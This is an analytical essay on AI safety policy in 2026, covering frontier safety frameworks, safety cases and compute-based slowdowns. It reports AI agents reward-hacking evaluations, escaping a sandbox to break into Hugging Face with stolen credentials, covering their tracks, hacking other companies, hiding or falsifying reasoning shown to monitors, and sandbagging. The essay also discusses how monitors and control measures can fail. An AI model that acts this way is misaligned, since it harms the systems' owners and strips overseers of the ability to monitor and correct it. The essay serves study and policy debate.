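The automated researchers reduced failures but did not eliminate them. In two of the runs on sycophancy, they closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. A monitor also caught them cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. This is itself reward hacking, one of the problems they were assigned to fix. None of the cheats that the monitor caught became a reported method, but it is unknown how many it missed.

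#### Why known failures are the easier ones

The automated researchers succeeded because they had a score to improve. Someone had already noticed each failure, understood it well enough to write tests for it, and checked that the tests worked. Chen and colleagues chose such failures for this reason, and they point out that new or very rare failures may have no tests.

People can foresee in general terms that a highly capable model might deceive its developers in some unfamiliar way, but an automated researcher cannot improve a score on that problem until someone produces an example of it. The experts who studied shared computers in 1972 faced the same limit.

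If all failures had a common cause, fixing the known ones would also fix the rest. The results slightly support this idea, since the methods worked on an unseen test of the same failure. But the methods did not generalise well when the automated researchers had only one test to improve, so even for a single failure, generalisation depended heavily on having a variety of tests. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive a long period of further reinforcement learning, which could undo them.

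The speed of experiments is another limit. An automated researcher can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour to test. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so each experiment to study them also takes days. Capabilities research often gets quicker feedback, because it is easy to check whether a program runs. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that automated research will speed up alignment less than it speeds up capabilities.

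One proposal is to train a model to predict which new failures the next generation of AI will have, based on how earlier generations turned out. Developers could then write tests for those failures in advance. The forecasting model could learn only from failures that somebody eventually noticed, so it would be least reliable at predicting those that AI models are good at hiding.

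## What AI developers did when their safeguards fell short

AI developers had planned for the possibility that research would not deliver a safeguard in time. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, compared the early policies of three companies. All three companies had set conditions for halting development or deployment if their protections were not good enough.

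These policies, which companies now usually call frontier safety frameworks, consist largely of if-then rules. A company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards it will need once a model has that ability. If a model gains the ability before the safeguards are ready, the company has to stop until they are.

### Planning for safeguards that did not exist

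Some companies admitted early on that they could not yet build the safeguards for their highest risk levels. Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, did not include requirements for its fourth safety level. The company warned that these might depend on unsolved research problems, such as using interpretability to show that a model is unlikely to do something catastrophic. In its framework of early 2025, Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring as a first defence against models that deceive people, but said that models able to reason in ways people cannot monitor might need further safeguards, which researchers were still trying to develop. OpenAI has since measured a drop in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, which makes the need for such safeguards more urgent.

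In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research group SaferAI scored 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and found similar gaps across the industry. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI called the safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" because most companies had only described research they hoped to do.

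Immature technology explains at most part of these low scores. A company that matched the best of its rivals on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall consists of commitments that at least one company had already made. The difference was largest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where copying the best would raise a company from the median of 20% to 75%. For analysing and evaluating risks, it would raise the score only from 17% to 39%. SaferAI suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods of analysing AI risk are still in development. The scores measure written commitments, though, and a company may do more or less than it promised.

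### Promises to pause

A company can cope with a missing safeguard by promising to pause development, provided it keeps the promise. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

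OpenAI had added a similar exception to its framework in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), the company can relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

In both cases the company knew how to stop training a model but did not want to fall behind. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a single company, and it may be more honest to withdraw a promise than to break it later. But SaferAI points out that when several companies measure risk against what their competitors do, their standards can weaken together. If one company released a model carelessly, all the others could use that to justify lowering their own standards.

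### Protecting model weights from the most capable states

Even a company willing to pay for every safeguard in its framework would struggle to protect its model weights from theft. In 2024, RAND listed 38 ways to steal them and defined five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. RAND pictured such an operation as about a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and judged that no company could reach the highest level yet.

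Model weights are hard to protect from a capable state, partly because nobody can show that a large body of software has no exploitable errors. The state may know of errors that nobody else has found, and it can also recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery. The company can't lock the weights away, because the chips that run the model need them in a usable form.

A promising partial defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. Over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second, a thief could copy a model with a trillion two-byte weights in about half an hour. At one megabyte a second, the theft would take 23 days, and the company would have a good chance of noticing. The limit does much less to protect the company's research, because a one-megabyte document explaining how to train such a model could still be copied in a second.

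The companies lack the security to protect model weights from the attackers RAND had in mind, and even governments may not have proven that they can do so. This doesn't excuse every theft, because many attackers are far weaker and known methods can stop them.

### The failures of 2026

In 2026 developers had to decide what to do about models whose safeguards had failed or might fail. The table sorts four events by the state of the safeguards involved. The verdicts are matters of judgement, and much of the evidence comes from the developers' own accounts.

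| Event | Unused safeguards | Unproven or missing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Adequate monitoring, isolation from the internet | Missing: training that reliably prevents cheating |
| Misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google | Checking the connection, monitoring | Missing: training that keeps a model within its limits |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | None clearly both cheap and sufficient | Unproven: alignment outside tests, monitoring of subtle misbehaviour |
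| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | None, because OpenAI held the model back | Missing: a way to prevent unauthorised actions at that level of ability |

#### Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped their test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the evaluation. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

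Nobody had the technology to prevent every part of the incident. OpenAI could neither train agents that were certain not to cheat nor prove that its sandbox had no holes, and Hugging Face could not repair a flaw it didn't know about. But stopping the agents at any one of several points would have been enough to prevent the incident.

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test, and that the company's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Developers can have a good reason to switch some safeguards off, since they cannot measure how well a model hacks while a filter is blocking its attempts. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which can observe the model without interfering, or to isolating the computers, as the American military did with its secret files in the 1970s.

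OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face in the recording. The replay probably overstates how well the system works, because its designers already knew what had happened. A fairer test came in September, when another model reached the internet during training and the system flagged it within 15 minutes.

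OpenAI had the expanded system running within a few months of the break-in, and the system's methods were mostly known beforehand, so the company could probably have had it running earlier. The break-in therefore looks mainly like a failure to use available safeguards.

It was harder to find out afterwards what the agents had done. Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said the agents had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. His colleague Alan Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable". Ordinary technology can store the records where no agent can change them, but interpreting them reliably may require new methods.

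#### Misconfigured tests

Three other developers disclosed similar accidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company after a misconfigured test by the security firm Irregular gave it access to the internet. In September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. It had guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

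These are clearer examples of unused safeguards. Engineers know how to check whether a computer can reach the internet. Anthropic also said it had been running Claude without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Nobody can read 141,000 records as they come in, so without automatic monitoring the company was likely to discover the break-ins only later. Some of the victims had also neglected simple precautions, such as choosing good passwords.

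Technology still played a part, because a badly configured test does little harm when the model is bad at hacking. As models improve, more ordinary engineering mistakes become dangerous. Precautions that would have been excessive in 2024 were necessary by 2026, and four leading developers were slow to adjust.

#### Safeguards that companies reserve for customers

Chan believes this is a general pattern. In September 2026 he told reporters that models inside the companies often had not gone through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this may have contributed to some of the recent incidents but did not name one. The statements by OpenAI and Anthropic support his claim for the incidents they describe, but do not show how common the practice is.

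Part of the explanation may be that companies designed many of their safeguards to stop customers from misusing a model, and they trust their own staff. This reasoning fails when the danger comes from the model itself, since an agent can escape from a test before it has any customers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covered released models, and internal ones only "in some cases". California already required large developers to publish frameworks that cover internal use, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. SaferAI notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

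OpenAI changed its practice after July. It reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It also has its strongest models try to break out, so that it can find weaknesses before a model in training does.

#### Two models and two decisions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, although Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the model was better at avoiding monitoring. 80,000 Hours says that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe and that OpenAI released it anyway. This is close to what Apollo reported about its own tests, but it leaves out other evidence, such as Astra's much lower rate of unintended outcomes in office tasks. The safeguards were unproven, and although OpenAI had reason to think that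 Astra behaved better than its predecessor, it could not reliably confirm this.

Later that month OpenAI halted the rollout of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. The company had evidence that its safeguards were not good enough and could have released the model anyway, so holding it back counts in OpenAI's favour. The company also admitted in November that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

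The two decisions suggest that OpenAI will release a model when the evidence about its safety is inconclusive and hold it back when the evidence is bad. Many companies treat their products this way, but it creates a problem when the product can detect that it is being tested. A model may then be released because it hid a tendency to misbehave that would otherwise have kept it in the laboratory. Two decisions are weak evidence of a rule, however, and OpenAI has not published everything it knew about either model.

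### Warnings and delays in November

By November, some employees doubted that better testing would be enough. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Her sources said researchers had not found technical ways to control these models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors.

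Mills spoke to more than two dozen people for Axios but named none of them, so readers cannot check what those people had seen. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Parts of the account match what OpenAI had published about Astra, but outsiders cannot verify the new and more serious claim that researchers could not reliably control or contain some models even in internal tests.

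Some people at the companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. This would protect the public from criminals who might misuse a model, but it would do little about a model that escapes, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The delay was mainly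 to improve the protection of its weights and the new model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

Anthropic will extend the delay in training its latest AI model if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

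#### What Anthropic wanted the time for

Mathur lists some of Anthropic's work in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company has set up highly restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research onto similar ones, which should help protect its methods as well as its model weights. It is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. It now assesses how a major new training method will affect safety and monitorability before adopting it. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

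Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei said that AI tools were uncovering flaws on this scale across the industry. Many of the flaws may have been minor, but with so many, some of the company's exposure probably came from weaknesses it could fix, well below the level of security that RAND considers out of reach. Six weeks is enough time to fix many known flaws, but it is very unlikely to be enough to secure the model weights against the most capable states.

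Anthropic's revised framework seemed to demand less than this delay, since its rivals were close behind. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to other news, but they evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. This is weak evidence that companies can afford a short pause more easily than they often imply.

#### Are the right choices enough?

Amodei's case for continuing to develop AI rests on his view that developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. He considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody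 could build AI safely.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei asserts the theory without arguing for it. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

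Their disagreement is largely about which safeguards are missing. The accidents of 2026 support Amodei's view, because more careful work would have prevented most of them, but they are less helpful as a guide to later systems. A developer's ability to look inside a model depends only partly on its choices, because even a careful company may need interpretability methods that have not been invented.

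### The dispute over safety cases

Requiring a safety case can make developers more careful because it puts the burden of proof on them. If the evidence about a model is inconclusive, the developer has not made its case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic had a similar plan for the risk that a model pursues goals of its own. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the company's promise of an "affirmative case" that it had reduced such risks to acceptable levels.

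OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. A full safety case is the eventual goal rather than an immediate requirement. OpenAI calls it an "aspirational north star" because it expects each new level of capability to bring complications that make AI harder to assess than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

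The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what guidelines for safer training might cover. A developer would try to avoid rewarding a model for cheating, track how often the model recognises tests, and block progress if that rate passes a set threshold. It would attack its own sandboxes to find their weaknesses and keep records that no agent can alter. A live monitor would alert a staff member and pause the run if the model did something seriously wrong. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model.

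#### Westover's objection

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Alek Westover (2026) criticises a rule under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if they are not convinced. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under great pressure to let AI progress continue. He expects that they would officially certify dangerous models as safe.

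SaferAI describes three usual ways of arguing that a model is safe, and their limits help to explain Westover's pessimism. The inability argument is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, so it does not apply to the models Westover has in mind, which by definition can. The control argument is that the safeguards would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it, which is harder to show when the model can evade monitors. The alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to try, but much of the evidence comes from tests that models increasingly recognise as tests.

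Westover also thinks that blocking deployment would come too late, because a company could develop a dangerous method and lose it to a spy without deploying anything. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects. A promise to stop later is less convincing to rivals than stopping now. If companies could get into trouble for what their models do in tests, they might run fewer tests.

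He would prefer simple limits now, such as a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment.

#### The best answer to Westover

The complaint about timing applies less to OpenAI's proposal, which would stop a developer during training, before the model is ready to deploy. Amodei has also proposed that companies assess alignment, monitoring and security before they begin to train a frontier model. A company would then have to justify its security in advance, though the danger of theft would remain.

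Westover's stronger argument is about evidence. The best reply is that, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains, a safety case only has to show that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Perhaps nobody can show that a highly capable model is safe wherever people use it, but it is much easier to argue that the model can do little harm on an isolated computer, with a few trained people reading its output. The developer can assume that the model is hostile and test the barriers by having other strong models try to break through them.

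A safety case for tightly contained training would still have gaps. The models doing the testing might deliberately underperform, and Astra has shown that it can do so on request without monitors reliably catching it. The model being trained might also persuade someone reading its output to help it. The case gets weaker as the developer gives the model more access, which is also what makes the model most useful. Westover is therefore probably right that nobody could, even in theory, make a compelling case for releasing such a model to millions of customers with tools and an internet connection. He seems to go too far if his claim also covers tightly contained training.

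The second steamboat law gave inspectors a pressure test that a boiler could visibly fail, which suggests a way to make approval harder to grant. Auditors who are asked whether a model is "acceptably safe" are in much the same position as inspectors under the first law. It would be better to ask them whether the training computers can reach the internet, or what share of staged escape attempts the monitor detected. A model that passed every such test could still be unsafe, but a failure would be hard to dismiss.

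Imperfect auditors may also be better than none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the models companies want to deploy are dangerous. Auditors who catch only half would still stop ten. Requiring audits would make things worse if the prospect of approval led companies to put forward more than 40 dangerous models, or if governments adopted the requirement in place of a stricter rule. Westover's fear of a false stamp of approval is mostly about the second outcome. That is a good reason not to let safety cases replace fixed limits on AI development, but a government could have both.

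Safety cases would probably help most with failures like those of 2026, in which safeguards existed but the developers had not used them. A company can record whether its monitoring is switched on without a theory of how its model works internally, and someone who has to sign that statement has a reason to check.

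## Whether slowing development could buy the missing time

A company can switch on a safeguard it already has in less than a day, but missing and unproven safeguards need research. Slowing AI development will therefore help only if it gives researchers roughly as much time as they need. Nobody knows how long the research will take, and informed guesses differ by years.

### How much time the safeguards need

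In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that even another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment. He would also use the time for interpretability, testing and running the companies more carefully, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

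Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI systems do much of the research.

These two views are closer than they sound. Cutting a risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, to use invented figures, would be a large reduction, but 5% is still far from very small. So two more years could achieve what Amodei hoped for in September and still fall short of the very small risks he wrote about in November. Neither man is neutral, since Amodei's company would bear much of the cost of a long delay and Lifland's group is known for warning that AI will soon advance very fast.

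Surveyed AI researchers are divided on whether slower progress would be better. In October 2023 Katja Grace led a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them read a short argument that a machine pursuing a badly specified objective could do great harm, and about 57% of those rated this problem "harder" or "much harder" than other problems in AI. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% of respondents chose a slower pace, 38% chose a faster one, and the rest chose the current speed.

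The survey gives no estimate in years, so a researcher who expects alignment to take three years and one who expects it to take thirty could both have ticked "harder". Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and most respondents worked on AI in general, not on alignment. They also answered before anyone had seen agents break out of a test.

Specialists have recently misjudged even AI capabilities, which are much easier to measure than alignment. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier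 within three months of publishing the model behind them.

An expert's estimate of how long alignment would take is therefore weak evidence, whether it is two years or twenty. The historical cases provide a rough check. In those cases, people who already knew what their safeguard would look like needed two and a half to five years after committing to it. Researchers don't yet know what many of the safeguards for superintelligent AI would look like.

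### How the AI Futures model works

Estimates of how much time a slowdown would provide are more precise, but that precision comes from a model. The AI Futures Project simulates what happens as AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI. Its model treats an AI system's capability as the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Software improves through research, which needs labour and a great deal of computing power for experiments. Better AI supplies more of the labour, so progress can speed up, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

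The group doesn't know how strong any of these effects is, so it runs the model many times with different plausible values and reports the median result. It estimated one of these values by polling AI researchers.

A simplified version of the model shows what happens when a company has less computing power. Let S be the efficiency of its software and C the computing power it uses for research. The growth rate of S is then proportional to

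C^α / S^β,

where α measures how much research depends on computing power and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the company cuts the computing power for both its research and its training by a factor of k, it takes N times as long to get from one level of capability to another:

N = k^((α + β) / (1 + β)).

With the invented values α = 0.5 and β = 1, a tenfold cut in computing power makes progress about 5.6 times slower. A version of the AI Futures model with more realistic values gives a slowdown of about six times, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Progress slows by less than tenfold because research doesn't depend on computing power alone. But the company has to make up for its smaller training runs with better software, which requires ideas that are harder to find.

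### How much time a slowdown could supply

Lifland applied the model to the measures Amodei announced or proposed in November. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate the effect of their own proposal to cap the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They want to delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster.

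| Measure | What it would delay | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one model's pretraining six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before a new model helps to improve later ones | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
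| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| A 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |

The six-week delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives because Anthropic's researchers will keep working through it. When pretraining starts in January, they can use whatever they have learned since November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. The extra weeks may still help with the security and alignment work Anthropic wanted them for.

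The figures for the waiting periods rest on generous assumptions. The 14-day estimate depends on Anthropic continuing what it calls an experiment for as long as AI is taking over research. For the 60–90 day wait, Lifland assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei proposed the rule only for models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by releasing many modest upgrades.

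The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurd. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares them to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He supposes that Claude will reach a critical level after six more generations. Even if each wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 12 weeks. Lifland's median is lower, at four weeks, probably because an older model can continue research while the new one waits.

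The cap is a much stronger measure. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research. Reducing that to 15%, a 4.3-fold cut, makes progress about three times slower in the simplified model with the invented values. Progress that would have taken six months then takes eighteen, so the cap gains a year. Larsen and Dean call their figure a rough estimate and think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a longer-lasting agreement in place.

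Another model, from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), suggests that limits on computing power could gain far more time. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, and the paper derives from this that halving the growth of computing power would halve the growth of time horizons. Tests on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, gave this result limited support. If OpenAI's computing power grows as the company projects, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than if the recent trend continued.

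The paper's theory is based on a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI systems can now do much of it, software may keep improving even when computing power grows slowly, and the delay could be far shorter than seven years. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI doing AI research, which supports this possibility. The acceleration also makes modest slowdowns look less useful. If progress has doubled in speed, halving it would only restore the pace of 2024 and 2025, when safeguards were already falling behind.

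If these estimates are roughly right, the measures Anthropic has adopted gain days or weeks, and a strict cap might gain about a year. A year is near the lower end of what Amodei asked for, but far less than the many years Lifland considers necessary.

### The tools for slowing down

A limit on AI development works only if somebody can enforce it. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast companies automate AI development. They asked for this because they thought the existing tools were not good enough.

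People disagree about how much work is needed before a slowdown would be possible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that the US government could make American companies slow down today with almost no preparation. The policy analyst Anton Leicht is more doubtful, writing in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that practical problems make most methods "almost unworkable today". Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say that their preferred approach will be impossible without preparation now.

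They mostly have different methods in mind. A government can already order a complete halt, and Leicht expects politicians to use blunt measures like that if nobody gives them better ones. Fist and colleagues want a more selective approach. Once automated research passed a danger threshold, companies would move resources from the riskiest work to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Somebody would first have to define the threshold and find a way to measure it.

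Lifland and colleagues set out four options, each more precise and harder to run than the last. A temporary halt could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. A milder rule might reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. For AI research, the government could instead let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, a wait almost twenty times as long as Anthropic's. Independent assessors could also hold companies to a maximum level of risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe each month. A 1% monthly risk comes to about 11% over a year, and nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to say whether a company is above or below the limit.

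#### Counting the chips

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to check. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large data centre needs so much electricity and cooling that it is hard to hide. An inspector with access can count the chips inside, which is why Scher and Thiergart thought inspections could begin immediately.

Estimates of computing power are much less certain without access. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their computing power from data centres abroad. In April, before it built a new estimation model, ChinaTalk put the share at more than a third. Smuggling also makes chips harder to count. A former OpenAI employee found signs that companies had used Blackwell chips for six leading Chinese models, and they could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

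In November the United States began requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 top-end chips' worth of computing power. Data centres also have to answer questions about their customers. If the government enforces this, the rule will produce some of the records that a wider agreement would need, but ChinaTalk considers enforcement uncertain.

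#### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector who has counted the chips still doesn't know what they are computing. Anyone watching from outside would struggle to tell whether a computer is training a model or answering customers. Reinforcement learning blurs this distinction even inside the company, because the model produces answers just as it does for customers, and the developer then trains the model on those answers.

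Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job on its chips, with details such as the user, model and time. The company would classify each job by whether it made AI more capable, and publish the totals after an outside auditor had checked them. Conversations with customers that later feed into training would count towards capabilities.

An auditor could check the log for missing work by adding up the chip-hours. A company with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so its log entries, including idle time, must total that amount. If they fall short, the company has hidden something. An auditor couldn't use this check to find jobs with false labels or chips that the company never declared.

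Whether work is safety or capabilities research is hard to check even when everyone is honest. Work on making a model follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count a job as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, though they admit many cases are borderline. Lifland and colleagues suggest avoiding the question by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research. Companies would then have little reason to disguise their best ideas as safety research, because competitors would read them.

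To address the problem of trust, Amodei proposes putting independent evaluators inside the companies, with roughly the access an employee has. Some bank regulators already place supervisors among a bank's staff, and Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators could notice when the official log doesn't match what employees say in casual conversation, but they couldn't check every job themselves.

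The parts of such a system are familiar, since companies already keep logs and auditors already check accounts. But the combination is unproven as a safeguard, because no company has yet shown that outsiders could catch it breaking a limit it was determined to break.

#### Agreements between countries

Governments are poorly prepared to check one another. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference with contributors from many countries, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for sharing incident reports. The report recommends coordinated verification so that countries can check and compare how well safety commitments are carried out.

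Speed could be an even harder problem. Some plans for an international agreement rely on destroying a cheat's data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if detection takes several days, an intelligence explosion could already be over, or the cheat could have copied its model weights to safety. A cheat with millions of expert-level AI systems could also use them to look for weaknesses in the verification system.

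One reason to start an agreement early is that, while companies still need months to train a more capable model, an inspector who discovers cheating after a few weeks may be in time to stop it.

The table gives a rough judgement of what governments could enforce with existing means.

| Agreement | What inspectors would have to check | State of the tools |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary halt to frontier development in one country | That declared chips serve only customers | Usable now, with auditors inside the companies |
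| A cap on capabilities research in one country | That logs are complete and labels are honest | Unproven, but buildable from familiar parts |
| A waiting period before new models do AI research | Which model did which work | Unproven |
| A limit on a company's total risk | How dangerous each model is | Missing |
| A halt or cap shared by rival countries | The same, plus a search for undeclared chips | Partly usable for large data centres, unproven for hidden ones |
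| An agreement that holds during an intelligence explosion | Any breach, within hours or days | Missing |

Governments could first agree on limits they can already verify, as they did with the 1963 test ban. Pressure for the remaining limits might then fade, as it did after that treaty. A halt in one country also requires no technical breakthrough, so if the United States wanted a halt and didn't order one, it would be leaving an available safeguard unused.

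### The objection from competition with China

American officials usually object that China would not slow down. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Trump has rejected a slowdown for the same reason. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China's foreign ministry accused slowdown advocates of "fearmongering".

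The objection assumes that Chinese companies would carry on at the same speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they would slow down too, because much of their progress comes from following American companies. They train their models on American models' answers (distillation), buy training data a few months later than American companies do at a much lower price, and copy methods that others have already shown to work.

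ChinaTalk quantifies this using estimates from the research group Epoch and the Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work. Chinese models have appeared about seven months behind American ones on average. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation would then account for most of the difference between the two leads. The estimate is uncertain because there is little public evidence about how much distillation helps.

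If American companies stopped improving their models completely, Chinese companies might, on these figures, catch up in about seven months if they could keep copying existing models at today's rate, or in 13 or 14 months if they had to rely on their own work. A slowdown would reduce the American lead less than a complete stop. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or on automated research to use up a good part of the lead, but not all of it.

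American companies can also make copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to prevent copying on programming tasks, because the customer can still see what the model did and run tests on the result. Chinese companies seem to copy programming skills most, and these skills matter a great deal for automating AI research.

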